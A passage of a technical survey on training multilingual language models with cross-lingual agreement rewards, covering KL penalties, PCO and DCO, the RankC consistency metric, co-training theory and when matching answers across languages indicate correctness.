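Actual runs are also short. Elhady and colleagues trained for 160 steps with a learning rate of one millionth. PASMR clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20 percent in one update. With coefficients as small as theirs, run length and learning rate probably affect the final policy more than the penalty does.

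### What the penalty protects

According to Shah and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses the reference model might plausibly write. It should reduce drift in the model's language, overfitting to a flawed reward, and loss of skills the model had before training. In PASMR, it also protects the format learned in the supervised stage, including the markers around the English question.

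The KL penalty works best against responses in which every token is unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the policy learns to write 100 symbols, giving each a probability of 50 percent, while the reference model gives each one in a million. Each log-ratio is then 13.1, and with β = 0.01 the total penalty is about 13. This far exceeds a match score of 1, provided the score is counted only once per response.

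The penalty for a change of language is much smaller. If the policy starts a Swahili solution in English, the first word may have a high log-ratio, but the reference model would probably continue in English too, so its probabilities for the later words would be close to the policy's. If the reference model begins in English 1 percent of the time, a policy that always does so has a log-ratio of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046, which a small gain in the agreement reward would outweigh.

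LaCoMSA's switch to English when it had no language weight may be an example, although LaCoMSA used DPO instead of an explicit KL penalty. The original model already answered Spanish questions in other languages a quarter of the time, so the switch required little divergence from it.

The same reasoning applies to the risk that a PASMR policy learns to write easier questions. In the earlier example, leaving out a condition raised the expected reward by 0.27. Suppose the reference model leaves it out 2 percent of the time. With β = 0.01 and a score that counts once, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the omission by e²⁷, which makes it practically certain. Keeping its probability below 10 percent would require a β of about 0.16.

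The KL penalty does not measure whether an answer is correct. The reference model is an earlier copy of the policy, so it may make the same mistake, and the penalty is then larger for correcting the mistake than for reinforcing it. Suppose the reference model gives the wrong answer, 4, with probability 90 percent and the correct answer, 3, with probability 10 percent. Becoming certain of 4 produces a divergence of 0.11, while becoming certain of 3 produces a divergence of 2.30. At β = 0.01, both penalties are tiny compared with a reward of 1, so the reward determines the outcome. At a high β, the reference model's higher probability for 4 matters more.

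The divergence can also serve as a warning sign. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* advises watching it during training, because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. Shafayat and colleagues saw it jump when their self-rewarded training failed. A gradual shift to a wrong answer would be harder to spot, because raising that answer's probability from 60 to 100 percent adds only 0.51 to the divergence, or less than 0.002 per token in a 300-token response.

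A rapid rise in the divergence isn't always harmful. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with GRPO and with REINFORCE++, using a reward model that had learned to predict human preferences. The divergence rose faster under GRPO, which they took as a sign that GRPO was exploiting flaws in the reward model. Yet the two trained models scored almost the same on a test of chat quality, 46.8 and 46.7.

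### How strong the penalty is in practice

KL coefficients in label-free training are small, and some researchers leave the penalty out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) used no penalty in either the majority-vote run or the gold-label run of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. He et al. left it out by default. Some researchers also omit it when training with labels. Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, names DAPO as a method that removes the constraint.

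In the table, RLOO is an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other rollouts in its group.

| Study | Reward | Algorithm | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Agreement with English | REINFORCE++ | 0.01 |
| Elhady and colleagues | Agreement across languages | GRPO | 0.001 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote, one language | RLOO | 0.001 |
| He and colleagues | Majority vote, one language | GRPO | 0, with one test at 0.005 |
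| Wilson and colleagues | Majority vote or gold labels, one language | GRPO | 0 |
| Shah and colleagues | Gold labels | RLOO | 0.05 to 1 in the tests of k1 in the loss |

The β values are not directly comparable because the effect of β depends on the size of the reward. In the earlier example of the logarithmic reward with a pooled target, the wrong answer, 15, earned only 0.20 more than the right one. Dividing that gap by a β of 0.001 gives 200, so the optimum for fixed rewards would multiply the odds of 15 relative to the right answer by e²⁰⁰.

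Normalizing the rewards can weaken the penalty further. In that example, GRPO turned a gap of 0.20 between the rewards into a gap of 2.5 between the advantages. If the penalty is in the loss, as is common with GRPO, it isn't rescaled along with the rewards. The normalized rewards from an 11-to-9 vote then push against the penalty more than twelve times as hard as the raw rewards would.

He et al. tested the penalty directly in label-free training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems, in one language, with β set to 0 or 0.005. The penalty brought small early gains, made training more erratic, and delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Mini-batch size and the number of rollouts made more difference.

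Their theory had predicted that the penalty would slow the process. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions and that training swings between them. The delay may have been short simply because the penalty was too small to matter. In the one-parameter calculation with β = 0.005, raising an answer's log-odds by 5 weakens the reward's pull by only 2.5 percent. A small penalty would not explain the more erratic training, however, and the calculation ignores every token except the answer.

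One test at one small coefficient can't show what a strong penalty would do. Shah and colleagues tried higher values, but their rewards came from gold labels, so their results don't show this either. Zhao and colleagues and Elhady and colleagues each report a single coefficient for their two-language and many-language training, so the penalty's effect on wrong agreement between languages hasn't been measured.

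By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the policy's accuracy on a question can differ from the reference model's by at most √(KL/2). Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 percentage points under this bound requires a divergence of at most 0.005 per response. In the robe example, this corresponds to a penalty coefficient β of about 5, which is 500 times PASMR's.

The inequality limits gains as well as losses, so a policy that can't lose more than 5 points can't gain more than 5 either. An average gain of 15 points, like the one Elhady and colleagues reported for their 7-billion-parameter model on MGSM, requires an average divergence of at least 0.045. A penalty that allows this gain also allows an equally large loss.

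## Agreement with a frozen copy of the model

In the methods above that use a KL penalty, the reference model only limits how far training can move the policy. Penalized consistency optimization (PCO) also computes the agreement reward from the reference model, so the policy learns to agree with a frozen copy of itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced this reward in March in *Optimizing Language Models for Crosslingual Knowledge Consistency*, together with direct consistency optimization (DCO), which trains toward the same result with less computation. They named the method PCO and reworked the theory in the final version, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML under a new title.

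### The round trip

A model can answer an English question directly, or a translator can translate the question into Swahili and the model's Swahili answer back into English. Liu and colleagues call the model consistent when both methods give nearly the same distribution of answers. In their example of inconsistency, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra in English and Sydney in Swahili.

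Let x₁ be the English question and T₁₂(x₂ | x₁) the probability that the translator turns it into the Swahili question x₂. The round trip gives the English answer y₁ with probability

R(y₁ | x₁) = Σ T₁₂(x₂ | x₁) · π(y₂ | x₂) · T₂₁(y₁ | y₂),

where the sum runs over all Swahili questions x₂ and answers y₂, and T₂₁ translates back into English.

Liu and colleagues' definition allows one route's distribution to be raised to a power before it is compared with the other's. This keeps the order of the answers and changes only how strongly the model prefers one to another, so the two routes can agree without giving equal probabilities. The definition allows this because some differences in probability have nothing to do with knowledge. Gemma3-12B continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 90 percent of the time, but continues the German version that way only 13 percent of the time, and some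 of this gap arises because languages differ in vocabulary and in how the model splits words into tokens.

### Two strengths and a product

For an English question x, PCO minimizes

KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) − β₁ · E[ log R_ref(y | x) ],

where E averages over the policy's answers y, and R_ref is the round trip through the reference model. Swahili questions have the same objective with their own strength, β₂. In the previous section β multiplied the KL penalty. Here the penalty has a coefficient of 1, and β₁ and β₂ multiply the reward.

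The general KL optimum then becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · R_ref(y | x)^β₁,

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies the frozen model's distribution in one language by its distribution in the other.

Suppose the frozen model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Swahili, and Sydney gets the rest. With both strengths at 1, Canberra's product is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and Sydney's is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Rescaling gives Canberra 0.73 in both languages, so the more confident English answer wins out. If Canberra instead starts at 0.4 in both languages, the products are 0.16 and 0.36, and Canberra falls to 0.31. The frozen model already favored Sydney in both languages, and the optimum makes that wrong answer more likely.

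This sharpening happens because the exponents in the product, 1 and β₁, add up to more than 1. Consistency doesn't require it. With exponents of one half each, the two languages would still rank the answers identically, and Canberra would stay at 0.4 in the second case. A test that checks only the most probable answer can't detect the sharpening, which grows with the number of languages. In their largest experiments, Liu and colleagues aligned 12 languages with every strength set to 1, so the optimum multiplies 12 distributions. If there were only two possible answers and the right one had a probability of 0.4 in each distribution, its probability would fall to 0.008 at the optimum.

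The strengths also control which language's answers change more to match the other's. If β₁β₂ = 1 and translation is perfect, the Swahili optimum is the English one raised to the power β₂, so the two languages rank all answers in the same order. Setting β₁ to 0.1 and β₂ to 10 satisfies this condition and anchors English. The table gives the probability of the right answer when there are two candidates.

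| Frozen model: English, Swahili | Equal strengths: both languages | English anchored: English | English anchored: Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.79 | above 0.999 |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

Anchoring keeps the model's English answers nearly unchanged and moves its Swahili answers toward them. In the middle row, Swahili accuracy falls from 80 percent to almost zero because the model's English answer was wrong slightly more than half the time.

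### A target that does not move

The optimum depends only on the frozen model, so it does not change during training. The logarithmic reward of Elhady and colleagues has nearly the same form, but its target changes with the policy. Even if the target were frozen, and ignoring GRPO's normalization, their KL coefficient of 0.001 would mean that the target frequencies are raised to the power 1,000 at the optimum, compared with the power 1 for PCO at equal strengths.

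A moving target compounds a shared error, as a moving reference model does. If the new policy replaced the frozen model each time training reached the optimum, Canberra's probability would fall from 0.4 to 0.31, 0.16, 0.04 and then 0.002, instead of stopping at 0.31. In the favorable case, it would rise from 0.73 to 0.88 and then 0.98.

Evidence on targets that change during training comes mainly from majority-vote training in a single language. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the leading answer's probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is right. Wang and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME questions. Nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. The share of rollouts giving the most common answer rose toward 100 percent, and accuracy fell to zero.

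Shafayat and colleagues tested a frozen alternative, also in one language. Before training, they stored majority votes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they then used as pseudo-labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes, and performance was comparable.

Stored votes and PCO differ in their targets. A stored vote is a single answer, so under a weak KL penalty a long enough run can still make the policy certain of that answer, whether or not it is correct. PCO's target is a full distribution, and the optimum leaves some probability on the other answers. Neither method can correct an error already in the frozen model's target.

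### How DCO avoids rollouts

The reward in PCO is an average over the policy's own answers, so optimizing it directly requires sampling new answers as the policy changes. But the formula gives the optimum in advance, so DCO skips the sampling and trains the policy to match the formula on a fixed list of answers.

Take two candidate answers, a and b, to an English question x, and write x′, a′ and b′ for their Swahili translations. For English, the March paper's loss is, at a KL coefficient of 1,

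| log[π(a | x) / π(b | x)] − log[π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] − β₁ log[π_ref(a′ | x′) / π_ref(b′ | x′)] |,

and a matching term with β₂ covers Swahili. Each logarithm compares two answers to the same question, so the rescaling constant in the optimum cancels and nobody has to compute it.

In the first Canberra example, the frozen model's log-odds of Canberra against Sydney are 1.39 in English and −0.41 in Swahili. At equal strengths, the target in both languages is their sum, 0.98, or a probability of 0.73. Training lowers the English log-odds and raises the Swahili ones until both reach this target. The loss is zero when the log-odds for every pair of answers match those of π*. These log-odds determine all the probabilities, so DCO and PCO have the same optimum.

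DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the winning and losing responses widens. DCO doesn't label either answer as the winner. Liu and colleagues drew one random pair of candidates for each of 5,000 training questions on two of their three benchmarks. A question with ten candidates has 45 possible pairs, so the match on the other 44 depends on how well the policy generalizes, which the proof doesn't cover.

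The loss also replaces the round trip with a single lookup of the frozen model's probability of the translated answer to the translated question. This works if translation is invertible, meaning that every question and answer has exactly one translation, and translating it back returns the original. The guarantee of identical rankings depends on the same assumption, which fails even for ordinary words. Swahili has one word for uncooked rice, *mchele*, and another for cooked rice, *wali*, so the English answer "rice" has no single translation. The assumption holds trivially for the option letters A to D, but a mistranslated question still corrupts the target, and the error remains because the model is frozen.

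DCO uses no gold labels in training, but the benchmarks supply parallel questions and lists of candidate answers that include the right one. Someone with only Swahili questions would first have to translate them and come up with plausible candidate answers.

### RankC, a measure that ignores the truth

Liu and colleagues measure consistency mainly with RankC, which Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed to be independent of accuracy. For each question, a program ranks the M candidates by their probability in each language. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC is a weighted sum of these shares, averaged over questions:

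RankC = Σ w_j · P@j, with w_j = e^(M−j) / Σ_k e^(M−k).

For four candidates, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the top candidate counts most. Two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two candidates score 0.36. Two rankings with the same top candidate but the other three in reverse order score 0.85.

RankC's formula doesn't use the correct answer. This was deliberate, because the 2023 paper examined whether languages share a model's knowledge, and a mistake common to English and Spanish is evidence that they do. When RankC is used to measure progress in training, though, a shared error raises the score as much as a shared correct answer. The score expected by chance also depends on the number of candidates. Two random rankings score 0.38 on average with four candidates and about 0.16 with ten.

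A model that always ranked A first, then B, C and D, regardless of the questions, would get a perfect RankC. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) nearly produced such a model in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested INCLINE, which shifts a model's internal vectors for a weaker language toward those of a stronger one while the model is answering, without changing its parameters. When they fitted INCLINE on one benchmark and tested it on another with four answer options, the RankC of Aya-Expanse-8B rose by 26.5 points. Its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25 percent, which is chance, because the model now chose the same letter nearly every time.

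### Results on three benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested DCO on MMMLU, on the common-sense questions of X-CSQA, and on BMLAMA, a set of factual sentences to complete, such as "Berlin is the capital of". The answers are words in BMLAMA and letters in the other two. A response counts as correct if the model assigns the highest probability to the right candidate.

The table shows the results of aligning 12 languages at once on MMMLU, with RankC in percent. The gold-label runs used DPO with the correct option as the winning answer.

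| Model | RankC before | RankC change, DCO | RankC change, gold labels | Non-English accuracy, DCO | Non-English accuracy, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +10.6 | +12.3 | +9.6 | +13.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 | +6.5 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +2.7 | +3.0 | +1.3 | +4.2 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 | +5.3 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | +9.4 | +10.1 | +7.6 | +8.8 |

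English accuracy also rose by 0.4 to 7.5 points, so DCO avoided the losses that the same team found when they reran CALM. But a larger gain in consistency didn't always come with a larger gain in accuracy. Aya's gain in consistency was four times as large under DCO as under the gold labels, but its gain in accuracy was only a fifth as large. When Liu and colleagues applied DCO to the Gemma model already trained on gold labels, RankC rose another 3.7 points and accuracy fell by about half a point.

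Liu and colleagues computed the accuracy of the frozen target for Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU. A policy that matched this optimum exactly would score 77.0 percent in every language, because all languages would give the same answers. In English, the model scored 72.5 percent before DCO and 76.5 percent after. In the other languages it averaged only 67.7 percent after DCO, so training had evidently not reached the optimum there.

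Qwen2.5-14B also had the largest gain outside English when Liu and colleagues paired English with one language at a time. It gained 8.5 points on MMMLU, while the other four models in the table gained 0.5 to 3.0. Its starting scores look too low. Before training, it scored 56.4 percent in Portuguese, while the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 61.9. It also trailed the smaller model in Spanish, French, Italian, German and Korean. The larger model probably knew the answers but put its probability on the wrong letters for some other reason. DCO raised its Portuguese score to 69.7, and some of that gain likely came from fixing the answer format.

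In the same paired setup, the five models gained 12.2 to 17.6 points of non-English accuracy on BMLAMA, and RankC rose by 12.3 to 16.7. On XCSQA, non-English accuracy rose by 1.3 to 4.7 points. English accuracy on XCSQA changed by −2.5 to +1.1 points, but these changes mean little because the test has only 200 questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the gains are larger on BMLAMA because its answers are concrete words, which are easier to align than XCSQA's answer letters.

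A transfer test gives another reason to suspect that the gains come from the answer format. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, and its non-English accuracy in college mathematics rose by 12.4 points. The microeconomics questions can't have taught the model that much mathematics, so it more likely learned something about answering multiple-choice questions with four options.

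The later comparison by Qi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DCO, fits this reading. Training on BMLAMA, where the answers are words, barely changed the results on MMMLU, where they are letters. Training on XCSQA, which also uses letters, raised RankC on MMMLU by about 4 to 7 points, less than training on MMMLU itself. They confirmed that DCO improves consistency more reliably than CALM or MAPO, but when they paired English with other languages on MMMLU, their Gemma model's RankC rose by 12.1 points while its accuracy fell by 0.4. In von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), *PolyFact*, DCO's consistency gains also did not carry over to free-form answers.

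Some questions should have different answers in different languages. A Japanese speaker who asks whether to leave a tip after dinner should usually hear no, and an American should hear yes. Qi and colleagues checked whether DCO erases such differences. On multiple-candidate questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese or Persian, accuracy changed by less than 2 points, mostly upward. In open-ended answers about everyday life, non-English accuracy dropped in several runs, by up to 4.3 points. None of this training used culture-dependent questions, so the tests don't show what would happen if it did.

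### Swahili and Yoruba

Liu and colleagues studied the strengths by aligning English separately with Swahili and with Yoruba, two weak languages they had left out of the 12-language experiments. The table gives the results for Swahili, where RankC began at 49.4 percent.

| Strengths (English, Swahili) | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | RankC after | English answers changed | Swahili answers changed |
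|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 10 (English anchored) | +3.25 | +4.24 | 56.6 | 19% | 54% |
| 1 and 1 | −4.80 | +2.29 | 59.2 | 27% | 50% |
| 10 and 0.1 (Swahili anchored) | −11.74 | +0.18 | 59.5 | 34% | 45% |

Only the setting with the lowest RankC improved both languages appreciably, and the setting with the highest RankC did the most damage. At equal strengths, English lost about twice as much as Swahili gained.

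The result was starker in Yoruba, where the model was weaker still. At equal strengths, RankC rose from 45.7 to 57.2 percent, while accuracy fell by 15.9 points in English and 1.2 in Yoruba. RankC alone would have made the run look successful. With English anchored, accuracy rose by 3.0 points in English and 1.4 in Yoruba.

The loss probably occurred because the model favored wrong answers in Yoruba strongly enough to outweigh its English preferences, for example through a bias toward one letter. Uniform guessing in Yoruba would not explain the loss, since equal probabilities cancel out of the product and leave the English ranking unchanged. Imperfect training could also have contributed.

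Anchoring brings back the pivot language, so we again need to know which language to trust. Liu and colleagues advise anchoring on the better language and suggest choosing the anchoring strengths on a small validation set, which requires some gold labels. They also recommend tracking how many answers change in each language. This requires no labels and can reveal unwanted changes in the language meant to stay fixed, but it doesn't distinguish corrections from new mistakes.

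### Small runs with fresh rollouts

DCO uses listed candidates, so its results alone don't show that the reward is useful when a model writes out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested this in a pilot experiment with English and Chinese. They had the current policy write its own solutions, then trained it with online DPO on preferences derived from the PCO reward. The frozen model still supplied that reward, so the target stayed fixed.

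| Model and benchmark | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 89.2 → 90.0 | 83.6 → 86.8 | 84.7 → 86.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 90.3 → 92.3 | 87.1 → 88.1 | 87.7 → 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMMLU | 66.2 → 70.1 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 68.9 → 72.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMMLU | 71.9 → 72.4 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 70.9 → 71.8 |

Every figure improved, most by 1 to 3 points. Liu and colleagues call this a feasibility check. It covers one pair of languages in which both models are already strong, so it doesn't test the situation that caused the damage with Yoruba.

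The last column reports the number of questions the model solved in both languages divided by the number it solved in at least one. This is not RankC but the kind of measure RankC was meant to replace, and it has the opposite fault, because it leaves out questions the model gets wrong in both languages.

On MMMLU, the accuracy and overlap figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave wrong answers in both English and Chinese to about 26 percent of the questions before training and about 25 percent after. If its wrong answers differed between the two languages at first and training made them identical, RankC would rise while accuracy and overlap stayed the same. Counting the identical wrong answers before and after training would reveal this change, and both benchmarks already have the gold labels needed to do it.

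## When agreement points to a correct answer

Rewarding agreement relies on the assumption that matching answers are more likely to be right than answers that differ. This assumption is safe when the model's errors in one language are independent of its errors in the other. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Swahili, its errors are independent, and it picks each of k possible wrong answers equally often. Both answers are right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. They are the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.4 / k, or 0.08/k.

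On a yes-or-no question, k is 1 and a matching answer is right 86 percent of the time. This rises to 95 percent with four options and 99.8 percent when the answer is a number with 100 plausible wrong values. With that many wrong values, even a weak model would produce good pseudo-labels. If its accuracy were 30 percent in English and 20 percent in Swahili, a match would still be right 91 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent on a four-option question. In practice, though, wrong answers cluster. A model that misses the word "half" in the robe problem answers 4 in any language, so there are far fewer likely wrong answers than possible numbers.

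### Co-training and its two views

The classic form of this argument comes from Blum and Mitchell's *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). They wanted to classify university web pages with only a few labeled examples. A program can classify a page by its own words or by the words in links that point to it, and they called these two sources "views" of the page. A link that says "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty member's page. A classifier that uses link text can therefore label pages for a second classifier that uses the pages' own words, and the second can do the same for the first.

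Their proof that this works needs two assumptions. Each view must be enough to determine the label, and the views must be conditionally independent, which means that among pages with the same label, the words on a page don't help to predict the words in its links. The first classifier's mistakes then act like random noise for the second, and this noise averages out over many pages. If a program can learn the kind of rule in question from randomly mislabeled examples, it can use unlabeled pages to improve a starting rule that is slightly better than chance to almost any accuracy.

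Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, derived a limit on the error from the agreement itself. Let d be the rate at which one classifier disagrees with the other, measured separately for each label the other assigns. With a large sample, conditional independence and d below one half, the classifier's error rate is at most

d / (1 − 2d).

Classifiers that disagree on 10 percent of pages can therefore be wrong on at most 12.5 percent. Measuring the disagreement rate d requires no gold labels. The result also covers classifiers that give no answer on doubtful pages.

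However, the bound holds only up to a renaming of the labels. Two classifiers that both swap the labels "course page" and "faculty page" agree perfectly. Dasgupta and colleagues need a small set of gold labels to rule this out. Blum and Mitchell point out that with two labels and full independence, only four labelings produce complete agreement: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. The starting rule has to lean toward the correct one. A language model's earlier training determines which way it leans, and the theory offers no guarantee on questions where it leans toward a wrong answer.

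The independence assumption is the weak point. Blum and Mitchell first call it somewhat plausible for web pages, since one person writes the page and another writes the link to it. They then suggest that their theorem shows why it is not so plausible, because an assumption that leaves only four candidate labelings is very strong. Dasgupta and colleagues say it is at best approximately true in practice.

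### One model asked twice

A question and its translation are less independent than a web page and its links. Blum and Mitchell note that unlabeled examples may not help at all when the two views are always identical, and a good translation has nearly the same content as the original. If the model also processed both languages the same way, agreement between English and Swahili answers would be no more informative than agreement between two English rollouts.

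Models treat languages differently, so rewarding agreement can teach them something. *MultiLoKo* (2025) tests local knowledge in 31 languages. Of the questions that even the best models got right in at least one language of a pair, they got fewer than half right in both. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, in seven languages. Two English solutions to paraphrases of a question were more alike than an English solution and one in another language. Changing the language therefore changes the reasoning more than rewording the question does. It probably changes some of the errors too, but the study compared only solutions with correct answers, so it didn't measure this directly.

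Many errors still have a common cause, such as the difficulty of the question. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90 percent accuracy in each language, and half are hard, with 30 percent. Overall accuracy is 60 percent, so if errors were independent across all questions, both answers would be wrong on 16 percent of them. If errors are independent only within the easy group and within the hard group, both answers are wrong on 25 percent.

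A faulty question can also mislead the model in every language. Von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact, a set of multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. While checking it, they found an English question about "the 1979 film Darr", although the film came out in 1993. Any translation of that question would repeat the mistake. When most strong models failed a translated MGSM question, Peter and colleagues took this as a sign of a bad translation and had the question retranslated.

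The shared parameters also produce response biases that have little to do with knowledge. In *SWORD* (2026), which tests whether models reject false statements, Qwen3's responses looked stable across languages, but the paper attributes this to a strong bias toward rejecting statements. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FirmCORE*, found the opposite bias. They gave models profiles of two firms, in Chinese or English, and asked whether the firms had a reason to collaborate and, if so, how. Gemma3-12B found nearly every real opportunity in the Chinese profiles, but only 36 percent of the opportunities it reported were real. For 38.8 percent of the pairs, it gave the same wrong answer in both languages. Qwen3.6-27B, the most accurate at detecting opportunities, did so for 21.5 percent.

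An early version of PolyFact had a shortcut that would let a model agree with itself across languages without any knowledge of the question. A program that picked the option that was most often correct elsewhere in the dataset scored 70 percent, when chance was 25. An answer is equally common in all 12 languages, so a model using this shortcut would choose the same answer in each. Von Rad and colleagues replaced the wrong options, and the program's score fell to 29 percent.

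Even models with separate parameters share errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172. If their errors were independent, the models would need an average error rate of at least 49 percent, about the same as guessing, to all be wrong that often. Similar training texts are a more likely explanation. When one model answers in two languages, both answers come from the same parameters and mostly the same training data.

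Shared errors are less frequent in some tests. Sun and colleagues found that 225 of 11,401 pairs of matching answers, or 2 percent, were wrong, mostly on harder questions. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two other languages, which excludes those it failed in nearly every language. Their figure also isn't directly comparable with the percentages from Du and colleagues, which are shares of all pairs rather than of matching ones.

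*MuBench* (2025) interprets similar wrong answers across languages as a sign that the model's languages share internal representations and that there is room for improvement. That may well be true, since a correction in one language could then carry over to others. But an agreement reward does not correct answers that are wrong in the same way.

### How much a match is worth

Zhao and colleagues measured how often the target-language answer matched the English one in PASMR, the method that rewards agreement with English. The answers matched in 82 to 98 percent of cases when the English answer was right, and in 12 to 35 percent when it was wrong. A match is therefore evidence that the answer is correct, but how reliable it is also depends on how often the English answer is right.

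Let a be the model's accuracy in English, c the rate of agreement when the English answer is right, and w the rate when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agreed answer is correct is

ac / (ac + (1 − a)w).

If c = 0.90 and w = 0.25, both within the measured ranges, a model with 80 percent accuracy in English answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly. Its answers in the other language match 720 of the correct answers and 50 of the incorrect ones, so 720 of the 770 matching answers, or 94 percent, are correct. At 30 percent accuracy, 270 correct answers and 175 incorrect ones match, so only 61 percent of the matching answers are correct.

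| English accuracy | Questions with matching answers | Matching answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 97% |
| 80% | 77% | 94% |
| 60% | 64% | 84% |
| 30% | 45% | 61% |
| 20% | 38% | 47% |
| 10% | 32% | 29% |

A match multiplies the odds that the English answer is right by c/w, which is 3.6 here. If accuracy is below about 22 percent, an agreed answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. The ends of the measured ranges give factors from 2.3 to 8.2, so at 30 percent accuracy, an agreed answer would be correct between 50 and 78 percent of the time.

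Even when most agreed answers are correct overall, most of those on hard questions can be wrong. Suppose a training set has 800 easy questions, which the model answers correctly in English 95 percent of the time, and 200 hard ones, which it answers correctly 20 percent of the time. Average accuracy is again 80 percent, and 94 percent of the agreed answers are still correct. But 40 of the 50 wrong matches come from the hard questions, where the model has the most to learn and fewer than half of the agreed answers are correct.

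The calculation treats c and w as the same for easy and hard questions, which they probably aren't. On some hard problems, wrong answers scatter over many values and seldom match, while on others most wrong answers come from the same tempting mistake. Zhao and colleagues report the rates for right and wrong English answers. Separate rates for each level of difficulty would show which pattern is more common.

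Agreement can also become weaker evidence of correctness during training, because the policy gets the same reward for matching a wrong English answer as for matching a right one. In a hypothetical case where training raised c to 0.98 and w to 0.75 while English accuracy stayed at 30 percent, an agreed answer would be correct 36 percent of the time, hardly better than the English answer alone. But in the PASMR curves described earlier, English errors became rarer as the reward rose, so English accuracy can improve too, which would make a match more reliable.

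### When wrong answers are less confident

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives a different reason why right answers might match more often. It treats the answers in the weaker language as scattered around the model's answer in the stronger one, with no systematic error of their own. When the model is confident in the stronger language, its answers in the weaker one scatter less, so the two agree more often. On this account, a match mainly shows that the model is confident, so it is evidence of a correct answer only to the extent that the model's confident answers tend to be right.

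Liu and colleagues found this tendency in Qwen2.5-14B on the four-option questions of MMMLU. The entropy of the model's answer distribution averaged 0.41 on questions it answered correctly and 0.98 on those it got wrong. In natural logarithms, a distribution with about 90 percent of the probability on one option has an entropy near 0.4, while one split 65, 20, 10 and 5 percent has an entropy of 0.98.

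An example helps to explain why DCO, which trains toward the product of a frozen model's distributions in different languages, can improve accuracy. Suppose the correct option is B. In English, the model gives A 65 percent, B 20, C 10 and D 5. In Chinese, it gives B 90 percent, A 5, C 3 and D 2. Multiplying the two distributions and rescaling gives B 83 percent. B comes out ahead because the model is more confident in Chinese, even though the two languages have equal weight. A majority vote would have produced a tie because it ignores confidence.

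The explanation doesn't cover errors that the two languages share. The product makes these errors more likely, as it did with Sydney in the earlier example. The spread around the averages is also wide, with standard deviations of 0.41 for the right answers and 0.33 for the wrong ones, so the model must have been fairly sure of some of its errors. Liu and colleagues call confident wrong answers less common, but their experiment with Yoruba shows how much damage wrong preferences in a weak language can do.

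Their figures come from one model and one benchmark, with answers given as option letters. They don't show how often wrong answers match across languages, or whether the same confidence gap exists when a model writes out a solution to a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to reduce entropy, so a gap that exists before training may shrink during training.

### Counting the answers that became consistently wrong

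PolyFact has one of the few direct counts of consistent errors before and after training. Von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo-2, which learned mostly from English text, and the more multilingual Qwen2.5, both with 7 billion parameters. Their table shows the share of facts that each model answered consistently in all 12 languages, separately for correct and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Consistently correct (%) | Consistently wrong (%) |
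|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| OLMo-2, DCO | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-2, fine-tuning on gold answers | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-2, GRPO with gold labels | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, before | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5, DCO | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning on gold answers | 8.7 | 1.5 |
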